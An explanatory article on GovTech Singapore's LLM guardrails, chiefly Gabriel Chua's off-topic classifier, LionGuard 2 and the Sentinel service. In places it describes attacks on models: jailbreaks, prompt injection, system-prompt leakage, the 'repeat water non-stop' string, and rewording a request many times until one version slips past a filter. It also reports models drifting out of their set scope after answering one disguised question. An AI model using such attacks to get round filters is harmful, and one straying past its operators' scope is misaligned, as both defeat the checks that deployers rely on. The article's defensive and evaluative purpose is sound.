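# Gabriel Chua on building practical guardrails for LLM applications

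## Gabriel Chua's guardrail work and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write replies to whatever a person types. Developers adapt a general model to a particular application partly by giving it a system prompt, a set of instructions that tell it what the application is for. A guardrail is a separate filter that checks what users send to the model, what the model sends back, or both. Gabriel Chua worked on guardrails as a data scientist at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. In 2024 and 2025, he and his colleagues there published papers on how to build guardrails and released several guardrails for anyone to use.

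In its guidance for public-sector developers, GovTech gives the example of a chatbot that explains healthcare financing schemes to the public. Most people will ask it relevant questions, such as which scheme covers a hospital stay. But because it runs on a general-purpose model, it will also try to answer questions a financing chatbot should not, such as whether to stop taking a medicine. Some users will type abuse into it, and some will discover that it can write Python code. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) raise this last case, about a healthcare policy chatbot, in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*.

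The Python request is harmless, but Chua and colleagues call it off-topic because it falls outside the scope set by the system prompt. They distinguish this from a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get harmful or forbidden content out of the model. They still want to stop off-topic use because it undermines the application's purpose and can lead an organisation to give medical or legal advice by accident. Abuse needs a different check, since a message like "Your subsidy scheme is garbage and so are you" is rude but entirely on topic, and a filter that looks only for off-topic prompts should let it through. The medicine question is probably the hardest of these to catch because it shares so much vocabulary with the questions the chatbot is meant to answer.

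### Chua's roles and writings

Before GovTech, Chua was a policy analyst at Singapore's Ministry of Health, where he worked on healthcare finance, so the chatbot in the paper is related to his earlier work. He has degrees in economics from the London School of Economics and in business analytics from MIT. These details come from his speaker biography in *The One About Secure AI for Enterprises (ft. Cohere)*, an event announcement by Lorong AI, a Singapore co-working hub for people who build with AI.

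The off-topic paper came out in November 2024. Chua called it his first paper in a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, under the username gabrielchua. His co-authors were Chan Shing Yee, who worked on it as a GovTech intern, and Shaun Khoo, a GovTech colleague. Chua and Chan led the implementation and experiments, and Chua wrote the manuscript. The paper describes how to train a filter on prompts made up by another language model, so that a team can have a filter before it has any users. GovTech had been running the off-topic filter internally since September 2024. In *Work Experience*, Khoo lists the paper as accepted at a 2025 workshop on trust in language models, part of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

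*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, July 2025) describes a content filter for the languages people use in Singapore. Chua and Leanne Tan, also of GovTech, contributed equally. The other two authors were Ziyu Ge of the Singapore University of Technology and Design and Roy Ka-Wei Lee, who belonged to both institutions. Tan and colleagues published the paper again that November in the system demonstrations of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Khoo and Jessica Foo, not Chua, created the original LionGuard.

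Chua also wrote an article about LionGuard 2 on the blogging site Medium. *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, Thian's report for the news site GovInsider, used pictures from that article and repeated Chua's case for a local filter. Chua argued that moderation systems from Western companies fall short in Singapore because people there mix languages, switch between them, and use Singlish, the local colloquial English.

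Chua co-wrote two more 2025 papers, on testing rather than filtering. *MinorBench*, which he wrote with Khoo and Rachel Shong, is a hand-built set of prompts for checking content risks to children. *Measuring what matters*, with Goh Jia Yi as first author and Chua as fourth of six, sets out a framework for evaluating safety risks in real applications.

Lorong AI advertised talks by Chua on the same material. One, with Tan, was on LionGuard 2. Another, with Chua as the only speaker, was on RabakBench, a safety test set in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil on which 11 existing guardrail classifiers did markedly worse. The two data scientists also covered both projects in a members-only session, Lorong AI's *Praxis #007 (ft. GovTech AI Practice)*. Each announcement is about a paragraph long, and the methods and figures are in the written work. The programme of GovTech's *Building AI Responsibly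 Through Guardrails and Interpretability* lists Goh as the speaker for a similar GovTech talk in August 2025, "Safeguarding LLM Applications with Testing and Guardrails".

The guidance with the healthcare-financing chatbot is harder to attribute to a particular person. It is a chapter of GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook*, which the agency's AI Practice maintains for the Singapore public service. The chapter has no byline, and a line at the end gives its source only as "our original blog post". Its ideas overlap a good deal with those in the off-topic paper, which is not surprising because Chua and colleagues thank the AI Practice for feedback on their early drafts and plans. The overlap doesn't show that Chua wrote the chapter, so its advice should be credited to GovTech as a team.

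By February 2026 Chua had left GovTech for OpenAI, where he works with outside developers who build on the company's models. In *How I think about Codex*, a post linking to Chua's explanation of OpenAI's software engineering agent, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) described him as a Developer Experience Engineer for the Asia-Pacific region. Lorong AI listed him as a speaker again in his new role, this time on how to evaluate LLM systems, and in June 2026 he co-hosted an OpenAI meetup in Singapore about Codex. The guardrail papers all date from his time at GovTech, so he did not yet work for OpenAI when the LionGuard 2 team compared its filter with other systems, including OpenAI's moderation service.

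### What counts as a guardrail

GovTech uses the word "guardrail" only for a component separate from the LLM. A user's message passes through an input guardrail before reaching the model, and the model's reply passes through an output guardrail before reaching the user. An input guardrail can stop the Python request before it reaches the model. An output guardrail acts after the model has written its medical advice, so it can only keep the advice from reaching the user.

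Most commercial models also have safety built in, which is easy to confuse with guardrails. Developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT typically use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This changes the model itself. Chua and colleagues class it as alignment, and treat guardrails as an addition to it. A team can retrain or replace its guardrail without changing the model, which is convenient if the model belongs to another company and the team can't retrain it.

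Safety training is not enough to keep the healthcare chatbot on topic, and the more basic reason is that a developer trains a model for everyone. That training doesn't mark a request for Python code as wrong, and most users would find it a nuisance if it did. The request is out of place only because of the system prompt. Chua and colleagues make a version of this point when they write that off-topic prompts can get past alignment if the model hasn't been trained to spot breaches of scope.

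Developers often add an instruction such as "refuse anything unrelated to healthcare financing" to the system prompt. Chua and colleagues tested this as one of the alternatives to their own filter. By GovTech's definition, it isn't a guardrail, because the same model performs the task and enforces the restriction. If a user gets the model to ignore the instruction, there is no second component to enforce it.

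### Classifiers, LLM judges and embeddings

The simplest guardrail is a list of forbidden words. GovTech says such lists typically include profanities and banned subjects, but warns that they don't always work. In the healthcare case, a list containing "drug" would block questions about drug subsidies but let through "should I stop taking my tablets?"

Most newer guardrails use a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. The categories may be as simple as "acceptable" and "not acceptable". The classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, and a higher score means the text looks more like the unwanted kind. A classifier can also take more than one text at a time. The off-topic filter has to take the system prompt and the user's message together, because a request like "write me a Python function" is on-topic for a coding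 tutor but may be off-topic for another application.

An LLM judge does the same job without a specially trained model. The developer prompts a general LLM to decide whether a message is acceptable for a given application. This is usually called zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no worked examples. Such a judge needs no training data and is quick to set up, but it requires a second call to a language model for every message checked. The off-topic paper measured, among other things, whether this tradeoff is worthwhile compared with using a small classifier.

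Classifiers can be small partly because they often work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "How do I pay for dialysis?" and "Which scheme covers kidney treatment?" share no words, but their embeddings should be similar. The code on the demonstration page for GovTech's *LionGuard* shows how LionGuard 2 uses embeddings. The program sends the text to an OpenAI embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers, and then passes only those numbers to the LionGuard classifier. The large embedding model has already represented the text's meaning, so the classifier only has to learn which embeddings go with which kinds of harm.

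### Thresholds, precision, recall and F1

A filter acts when a message's score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. With the same classifier, a message that scores 0.62 gets through at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5. A filter's error rate therefore depends on its threshold, so anyone comparing two filters needs to know which threshold each team chose.

Researchers describe a filter's errors with a few standard measures. Suppose a filter receives 100 harmful messages and a larger number of harmless ones. It flags 80 of the harmful messages and 20 of the harmless ones.

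- Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserved it: 80 out of 100 flagged, or 0.80.
- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter caught: 80 out of 100 harmful, or again 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall), which also comes to 0.80.

For the healthcare chatbot, poor precision means that a person with a reasonable question about a subsidy gets a refusal. Poor recall means that bad prompts or bad answers get through. Moving the threshold usually trades one against the other. With some invented but plausible counts for the same 100 harmful messages, the trade looks like this:

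| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| High | 60 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because an ordinary average gives too high a score to filters that do well on one and badly on the other. A filter that flags every message in a stream of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of about 0.09. The ordinary average is roughly 0.55, which makes the filter look mediocre but usable. Its F1 is 0.17, which better reflects that a chatbot using this filter would refuse every message.

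But F1 doesn't show whether a filter tends to miss harmful messages or flag harmless ones. Thian reports an F1 of 87 per cent for LionGuard 2, against 58.4 per cent for its predecessor. A filter with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.80 would score about 87 per cent, and so would one with those two values swapped. An agency choosing a filter for a public chatbot might well want one and not the other. The middle row of the table has the highest F1, but it isn't always the best choice. If a missed message could hurt someone, the low threshold may be better, even though half of the messages it flags are harmless.

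Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. If the 20 harmless messages that the middle filter wrongly flagged came out of 1,000, its error rate on harmless messages is 2 per cent. A busier chatbot might receive 100 harmful messages and 10,000 harmless ones. With the same threshold, the filter would still catch 80 of the harmful messages, so recall would stay at 0.80. But it would also flag 200 harmless messages, and precision would drop to 80 out of 280, or 0.29. Chua and colleagues generated their off-topic data with equal shares of on-topic and off-topic prompts, whereas a public chatbot that people mostly use for its intended purpose would receive mostly on-topic ones. The precision they measured is therefore likely to be higher than the same filter would reach on such a chatbot.

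## Where to place filters and what to do with their scores

The healthcare-financing chatbot should check each message for personal data first, because it can't take the data back after sending it to another company's model. GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails* suggests Cloak, the agency's own detector for names, addresses and similar details, as well as Presidio, an open-source tool, and hand-written text patterns for simple cases. By GovTech's definition, a guardrail can adjust text as well as stop it. If a woman gives the chatbot her name and identity-card number and asks which scheme will pay for her knee operation, the application could mask the number and still answer her question.

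Other input filters check the same message. PromptGuard, a small 86-million-parameter classifier from Meta, scores it for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions meant to override the developer's. LionGuard scores it for abuse and other harmful content, and the off-topic filter compares it with the system prompt. GovTech warns that jailbreak classifiers learn from known attacks and may miss new ones, so it also advises developers to limit what users can type. For example, a form with fixed fields leaves less room for an attack than a free-text box. If the application needs a CV, an LLM can first check that the pasted text is one.

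The output filters then check the model's reply. LionGuard and Cloak run again, since a polite question can still produce an offensive answer or somebody else's personal details. A leakage filter checks whether the reply reveals the system prompt, which could help a user get around the prompt's instructions. The simplest version counts the words that the reply and the system prompt share. That could flag good answers from this chatbot, because they and the system prompt probably share many scheme names. The other option GovTech lists is to compare the meanings of the two texts.

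Checks for hallucination and relevance also belong on the output side. A hallucination is a statement that is false or that the source material doesn't support, and a reply is irrelevant if it doesn't address the user's question. To detect hallucinations, GovTech suggests comparing the reply with its sources or checking its citations. But it marks both topics as under development and names no tool for either.

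### GovTech's three principles

After a year of work on guardrails, GovTech settled on three principles: a guardrail should be performant, localised and fast; independent of the model; and actionable and configurable. The third mostly concerns what a team can do with the guardrail's scores.

GovTech argues that a filter usually has to be localised to flag the right things. A filter trained on general internet data will misjudge some terms people use in Singapore, and one built for a particular industry may not handle another's acronyms. The more localised a filter is, the fewer places a team can reuse it. Speed also matters because users wait while the filter runs, but faster filters tend to be less accurate.

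A team can easily replace an independent filter and test it on its own. Ant Group's AI security lab instead builds guardrails that use the model's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it generates text, so no second model has to process the text again (*SingProbe Technical Report*, 2026). But each model needs its own guard (Ant Group adapted guards for 29 open-source models), and a team that rents a commercial model usually can't access its hidden states. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a delay of roughly 45 to 90 milliseconds for this kind of guard and 200 to 600 for a separate guard that is itself a large language model. An independent filter can therefore add some delay, though a small classifier should add less than a large one.

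### Log, warn or block

A filter that returns a score from 0 to 1 can give an application more options than a yes-or-no filter. In GovTech's example, the application could log a message that scores up to 0.33, warn the user if the score is between 0.34 and 0.66, and block anything higher.

Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a similar middle category called "controversial". Its developers trained a strict version and a loose version of the model and labelled a text controversial when the two disagreed. In a hands-on review, *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, Arora (2025) thought the label wasn't worth having. It improved test scores only slightly, and every controversial message needs some further step. GovTech's warning band has the same drawback, since somebody has to decide what the warning says and what happens if the user carries on.

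The bands also depend on what the score measures. GovTech distinguishes severity (how harmful the text is) from confidence (how sure the filter is), and notes that providers typically offer one or the other. Blocking only text with a severity score above 0.66 deliberately lets mild rudeness through. If the score measures confidence, the same cut-off lets through anything the filter is unsure about, which might include a question about a dangerous dose.

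Confidence scores also need calibration. If a well-calibrated filter gives a set of messages a score of 0.5, half of them should be harmful. Suppose an application shows a warning for 200 messages that score about 0.5. The warning seems reasonable if 100 of them are harmful, but if only 10 are, 190 of the warnings are unnecessary. GovTech cautions that most machine-learning models are not well calibrated by default.

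A well-calibrated filter can lose its calibration when it moves from test data to real traffic. If a filter is perfectly calibrated on data in which half the messages are harmful, a score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1 that a message is harmful. If only 1 in 100 real messages is harmful, and they otherwise resemble the test data, those odds fall by a factor of 99, to about 1 to 2. Only a third of the messages that score 0.98 would then be harmful. A team can correct for this if it can estimate how common harmful messages are, which usually means labelling a sample of real messages.

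GovTech leaves the choice of thresholds to the product team. It suggests favouring recall in healthcare, where safety comes first, and precision in customer service, where the user's experience matters more. A chatbot that answers the public's questions about healthcare subsidies belongs to both categories, so it probably makes sense to set a threshold for each filter separately, with a low one for replies that look like medical advice and a higher one for rudeness.

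The team can use only one filter setting at a time. Arora noticed that the average F1 of 88.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen3Guard model took the better score of its strict and loose modes on each benchmark, a choice that no deployed application can make.

### Stacking filters

For systems that can run several filters, GovTech suggests favouring precision in each and relying on the combination for recall. It compares the filters to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are in different places. GovTech gives no numbers for this.

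Say 10,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are harmful. Each filter catches 60 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The application acts if any filter flags a message, and the filters make their mistakes independently.

| Filters | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 99 | 60% | 38% |
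| 2 | 84 | 197 | 84% | 30% |
| 3 | 94 | 294 | 94% | 24% |

The chance that all three filters miss a harmful message is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, so recall rises, as GovTech expects. But a harmless message also has three chances to set off a filter, so precision falls from 38 to 24 per cent.

An alternative is to lower the threshold of a single filter until it also catches 94 harmful messages. The stack is better if that would cause more than 294 false alarms. The advice to favour precision matters a great deal here, because if each filter wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, three of them would still catch 94 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 30, for a precision of 76 per cent.

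It is doubtful that the filters' errors are independent. Three toxicity filters trained on American web text will probably miss the same Singlish insult. If they miss exactly the same messages, the three together catch 60, the same as one filter. If their false alarms are still independent, they wrongly flag 294 messages, and precision drops to 17 per cent. If the false alarms coincide too, the second and third filters add cost without changing which messages are flagged.

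The arithmetic also applies only to filters for the same risk. PromptGuard doesn't check for insults, so it won't catch one that LionGuard misses. False alarms add up even when the filters cover different risks, because a harmless message has to pass every filter the application runs.

An application could instead block a message only when at least two of the three filters flag it. With the independent filters in the table, this rule catches about 65 harmful messages and wrongly flags 3. If only one filter flags a message, the application could log it or issue a warning.

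For a live pilot, the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, chose to run its output checks in one call to OpenAI's GPT-4o after each answer. According to *Output guardrails*, the team's record of the decision, a single combined check had been accurate in testing and had used fewer tokens and less time than several separate ones.

### Does a 95 per cent filter make a system 95 per cent safe?

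GovTech's bolder argument for separate filters is that if a guardrail is 95 per cent accurate at detecting language unsuitable for work, the whole system is at least 95 per cent safe, and the model deals with the remainder.

Accuracy is the share of all messages, harmful and harmless, that the filter judges correctly. It is a poor measure of safety when harmful messages are rare. On the traffic above, a filter that never flags anything is right about 9,900 messages out of 10,000, so it is 99 per cent accurate but catches no harmful messages. Choosing by accuracy would favour it over both the single filter in the table, which is 98.6 per cent accurate, and the stack of three, which is 97.0 per cent accurate.

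GovTech may have meant recall. A filter with 95 per cent recall does stop 95 per cent of one kind of harmful content, whatever the model does, as long as real messages resemble the test messages. Attackers will try to write messages that don't, and they can try more than once. If each reworded request independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A recall figure for one kind of content also guarantees nothing about personal data or bad advice.

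GovTech also makes a more modest argument, which is more convincing. A separate filter stays the same even if a provider changes its model or safeguards. The team can measure the filter's performance separately, so it knows what protection it still has when the model changes.

### Sentinel

GovTech offers these filters to government teams through Sentinel. An application sends Sentinel a text and a list of filters to run, and Sentinel returns risk scores from each. GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024) uses the example text "repeat water non-stop". Asking a model to repeat a word endlessly is a known way to make it misbehave, though the request looks harmless. PromptGuard gave the text 0.98 for a jailbreak, the off-topic filter gave it 0.29, and LionGuard gave it 0 in all seven of its categories. Under GovTech's example bands, the application would block the message on PromptGuard's score alone.

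GovTech lists five filters. LionGuard and Cloak work on input and output, PromptGuard and the off-topic filter on input, and a leakage filter on output. GovTech marks the leakage filter and the direct link to Cloak as "coming soon", and by June 2026 it had a public demonstration of a leakage detector on Hugging Face. Only Singapore public officers and government applications can use Sentinel, though anyone can download and run LionGuard and the off-topic models.

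In December 2024 Sentinel was in closed beta. GovTech told teams not to connect it to production systems and promised a production-grade service in 2025. The overview page of GovTech's *Sentinel*, last updated in May 2025, still calls it a proof of concept. That August, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) article *Responsible AI* (2025) said it was in pilot use across the public sector. By April 2026 it was part of the standard tools. Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reported that PlatformAI, where agencies build and test AI applications, offers approved commercial models with Sentinel guardrails built in.

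Sentinel is part of a suite called AI Guardian, where LionGuard 2 also runs. The suite's other main part is Litmus, a testing service. GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) explains that Litmus attacks an application to find its weaknesses, and the results help an agency decide which guardrails it needs. The entry on these tools in GovTech's annual report, *Building a trusted digital future together* (2025), gives no figures for how much agencies use Sentinel or how much delay it adds.

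### Objections to separate filters

Arora doubts that most applications need a separate guardrail. The developers of models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 have already trained them to refuse harmful requests, and a filter adds cost and makes every user wait. Arora ran two sizes of Qwen3Guard on rented processors and measured average delays of 1.02 to 1.42 seconds per request. A more powerful processor didn't shorten the delays. Arora makes exceptions for applications that handle personal data or work in a niche domain.

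The delay depends a good deal on the setup. Arora sent one request at a time to a general-purpose deployment of a model that writes out its verdict and a category. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guardrail that outputs a single token, allow or block. About 93 per cent of its input is instructions that are the same for every request, which helps keep it fast. At loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, its median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90 per cent of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds.

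Arora's point about refusals is harder to answer. Suppose the model itself refuses 90 of the 100 harmful messages in the earlier example. A filter with 60 per cent recall might catch 6 of the remaining 10, while still wrongly flagging 99 harmless ones. That is about 16 false alarms for each harmful message that the model would not have refused. The ratio gets worse as models get better at refusing harmful messages. GovTech doesn't measure how much its filters add to a model's own refusals.

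The case for a separate filter is strongest where the model's training can't help, as with personal data and off-topic requests. The healthcare-financing chatbot arguably falls under both of Arora's exceptions.

In May 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a contrasting objection. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that filters have to be cheap and fast, so they catch obvious problems such as hate speech but miss most of what creates legal liability. A chatbot can give plausible but wrong financial guidance, or treat a protected group unfairly, without using any banned words. They want organisations to test and monitor their systems in addition to using filters. All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI risk management vendor, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

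Some of their criticism applies to cruder filters than GovTech's. For example, they list systems operating outside their intended scope among the risks, which the off-topic filter is meant to prevent. But they are right about misleading advice. If the chatbot tells the woman that a scheme covers her knee operation when it doesn't, the answer is polite, on topic and free of personal data, so all five filters on Sentinel's list would probably let it through. GovTech names hallucination among the risks Sentinel protects against, but none of those five filters checks for it.

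GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) advises agencies to combine filters with testing, using Litmus to test before launch and applying Sentinel's filters before going live. GovTech plans more safeguards for AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Thian (2026), in *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*, reports that GovTech will check for offensive language in text entering and leaving the systems it is preparing for about 150,000 public officers. GovTech will also block the agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, regardless of a classifier's score.

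## Building an off-topic filter: small classifier or LLM judge

Before launch, a team building the healthcare-financing chatbot has no labelled user messages to train a classifier on. The team could write off-topic prompts by hand, but it can't think of everything people might ask. Chua and colleagues also argue that existing filters, which often rely on hand-picked examples or blacklists, flag too many acceptable messages. So they had a language model make up the users' messages.

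### Generating the data

They first defined what counts as off-topic and listed awkward cases, such as very short prompts, prompts in several languages and deliberate attempts to get around the scope. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write system prompts for imaginary applications, along with on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each.

A language model given the same instructions thousands of times tends to repeat itself. To prevent this, Chua and colleagues varied the subject and style of the system prompts, the length of the user prompts and the model's sampling settings, and added random seed words. They generated more than 2 million prompt pairs, and GovTech's *Off Topic Guardrail* collection lists the released dataset at 2.64 million rows.

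The examples needed no separate labelling, because GPT-4o was instructed which kind of prompt to write. Each label therefore records the kind of prompt requested, and a person might disagree with it in a borderline case. The paper suggests using simple rules or human checks to remove poor examples and duplicates.

The last step was to train a classifier on the pairs. It learns whether two texts fit together, so it doesn't need a fixed list of topics. A team with a new chatbot can download the trained classifier, give it the chatbot's system prompt and use it without further training.

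### Two ways to read a pair

Chua and colleagues trained two classifiers. One, a bi-encoder, processes the system prompt and the user prompt separately. A small embedding model with 33 million parameters turns each into a set of numbers, and further layers compare the two sets and produce a score. Since the system prompt is the same for every message, an application could in principle process it once and reuse the result.

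The cross-encoder joins the system prompt and the user's message into one text before processing them. It can therefore relate each word of the message to each word of the system prompt from the start, which usually makes this design more accurate. But GovTech's *Off-Topic Classification Model* page lists a limit of 514 tokens, probably fewer than 400 English words, for both prompts together. Chua and colleagues cut the bi-encoder's texts at about 1,000 tokens and recommend the bi-encoder for applications with long system prompts.

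### Results on synthetic prompts

The main test used 17,201 synthetic pairs that the team had held back from training.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| LLM judge, GPT-4o mini | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Instruction in the system prompt, GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Instruction in the system prompt, GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
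| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cross-encoder without the extra training | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

At least one figure in the fifth row is wrong, because a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.91 give an F1 of 0.88, not 0.91. GovTech's model page repeats the same numbers.

The bi-encoder and the judge have the same F1 but make different errors. If half the test prompts were off-topic, as in the full dataset, the judge wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the acceptable prompts and the bi-encoder about 1 per cent. At those rates, if a chatbot received 10,000 messages, 500 of them off-topic, the judge would catch 495 of the off-topic messages and wrongly flag 495 acceptable ones. The bi-encoder would catch 475 and wrongly flag about 90.

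Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings match, and it needs no training. Its F1 of 0.59 understates how well it separates off-topic prompts from on-topic ones. Given one of each at random, it ranks them correctly 89 per cent of the time. Its recall is low largely because of the threshold the team picked. Such good ranking from a crude method also suggests that many of the pairs are easy, more like the Python request than the medicine question.

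The trained classifiers also had an advantage over the judge, because GPT-4o wrote both their training data and the test. To check for this, Chua and colleagues tested the classifiers on pairs from other models. On 326 pairs from Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both classifiers again scored 0.99. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, recall fell to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. The paper reports an F1 of 0.99 for the bi-encoder on the Llama pairs, but its precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 imply an F1 of 0.93. The team didn't run the judge on either set.

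### Jailbreaks and harmful prompts

Chua and colleagues also claim that the filter catches jailbreaks and harmful requests, since a request for bomb-making instructions is irrelevant to a healthcare chatbot. To test this, they took prompts from other collections and paired each with a random system prompt from their own data. They report these shares caught:

| Collection | Cross-encoder recall | Bi-encoder recall |
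|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Singapore-specific harmful prompts | 0.74 | 0.86 |

These collections consist mostly of harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 1. The test therefore can't show whether the classifiers distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A harmless request for a pasta recipe is just as irrelevant to a healthcare chatbot as a harmful prompt.

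The scores are more useful as a second test of off-topic detection, because nearly all of these prompts should be off-topic for a randomly chosen application and they don't come from the team's own generator. The cross-encoder missed 1 per cent of off-topic prompts in the main test but 17 to 26 per cent here. The bi-encoder did better on all three collections, although it had looked weaker. The cross-encoder probably learned more of the patterns particular to GPT-4o's output.

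JailbreakBench, another collection, includes benign prompts as well as jailbreaks. The bi-encoder scored an F1 of 0.83 on it and the cross-encoder 0.72. The scoring counts flagging a benign prompt as a mistake, but a benign prompt with a random system prompt is itself off-topic, so a perfect off-topic filter would flag the whole collection. If half the prompts are benign, that filter's F1 would be 0.67, lower than either of GovTech's classifiers. To reach 0.83, the bi-encoder must have let through most of the benign prompts, which are the harmless but irrelevant requests it is supposed to stop.

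An off-topic filter is also poorly suited to catching harmful requests that are on-topic. Someone who asks the financing chatbot how to fake a disability to get a subsidy is still asking about subsidies, so the chatbot needs other filters to catch such requests.

### Speed and cost

On a Tesla T4, an older data-centre processor, the bi-encoder took 0.027 seconds per pair (about 2,200 pairs a minute) and the cross-encoder took 0.031 (about 1,900). Chua and colleagues didn't time the LLM judge or give a price for any method, so the paper doesn't show how much time or money the classifiers save.

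The time a small classifier saves depends on the judge. Arora's guard model was far slower than GovTech's classifiers, but the production guardrail that outputs a single token was about as fast as the classifiers, though it ran on different equipment. A judge that writes out its reasoning is slower than one that outputs a single token. The 4-billion-parameter guard model in *AdaGuard* (2026) produces 44 to 93 tokens a second, so 100 tokens of reasoning would take about one to two seconds.

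Users may not notice the delay from an input check. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that the check can often run alongside the main model's request. If the judge flags the request as off-topic, the application withholds the answer. The team still pays to generate that answer, but the added cost is small if off-topic requests are rare.

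Running costs also differ because the team pays for the judge by the token and for the bi-encoder by server time. If the chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, and each call to the judge includes a 500-token description of the scope and a 50-token message, the team pays for 55 million input tokens a day, less any discount for repeated text. The bi-encoder could process the same messages in 45 minutes on a T4, but the team would need to keep a server running all day. At 1,000 messages a day, the judge would use only 550,000 input tokens and would probably be cheaper than the server.

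### Limits of the classifiers

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not write like GPT-4o, and propose adding real prompts to the training data after launch. They tested mainly in English. They warn that the method works poorly for open-ended applications, where almost nothing is off-topic.

Conversations are another problem because the classifiers read one message at a time. Suppose a user asks which scheme covers dialysis and then types "what about my father?" Without the first message, the second appears unrelated to healthcare financing.

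NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* addresses this by taking the whole conversation as input. NVIDIA adapted it from an 8-billion-parameter language model using about 1,000 synthetic conversations. NVIDIA's test is also closer to real use than GovTech's. Two experts wrote 100 off-topic messages for conversations about banking, a subject absent from the training data. These made up 11 per cent of the users' messages. NVIDIA's page doesn't give the test scores. The model also outputs only "on-topic" or "off-topic", so developers can't set a threshold.

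### How the choice has changed since 2024

GovTech last updated both classifiers in November 2024, and the only published scores for them appear to come from GovTech itself. Artificial Analysis compared many newer guard models, but tested them on harmful prompts rather than off-topic ones.

The models that the classifiers protect have improved, so an instruction in the system prompt may now be enough. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models system prompts for 21 specialised assistants. They then asked legitimate questions, off-topic questions from a multiple-choice exam set, and the same exam questions disguised by another model to look relevant.

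| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

The best models of 2025 could therefore stay within scope fairly well without a filter, but smaller open models often couldn't. Llama 3.3 (70B) refused only 4 per cent of the disguised questions. Adding a sentence after each user message that told it to focus on the system prompt raised that to 85 per cent, and it still accepted 98 per cent of legitimate questions. The same sentence cut the share of legitimate questions that Gemma 3 (27B) accepted to 37 per cent.

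Lei and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to answer an off-topic question if it has already answered one. As an HR assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6 per cent of plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53 per cent after it had answered a disguised one. This is a good argument for a separate filter, because a classifier that reads each message alone isn't affected by earlier ones. Such a classifier may misjudge the question about the father, though, and it may not recognise disguised questions. Lei and colleagues didn't test separate filters.

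OpenAI's guardrails library uses an LLM judge for its off-topic check. In *Off Topic Prompts*, the developer describes the permitted topics in a few sentences, and a language model checks each message against them. The example uses GPT-5 and a confidence threshold of 0.7. The page gives no accuracy or speed figures and names no author. Chua later worked at OpenAI, but that is no reason to credit the check to him.

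Policy-adaptive guard models are judges trained to apply whatever written rules a team supplies. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes one that checks a text against each rule and names the rule the text breaks. Its training data include the same text under different rules, sometimes with different labels, so the model can't just memorise which texts are bad. It has a fast mode that gives only a verdict and a slow mode that reasons through the rules first. When the rules changed at run time, the slow mode was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

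A team could give such a model the rule "no advice on starting or stopping a medicine", which would target the question an off-topic filter is most likely to miss. According to inclusionAI's *SingGuard-2b-GGUF* page, a custom policy replaces the default one, so the team would also have to add rules for violence, hate and so on.

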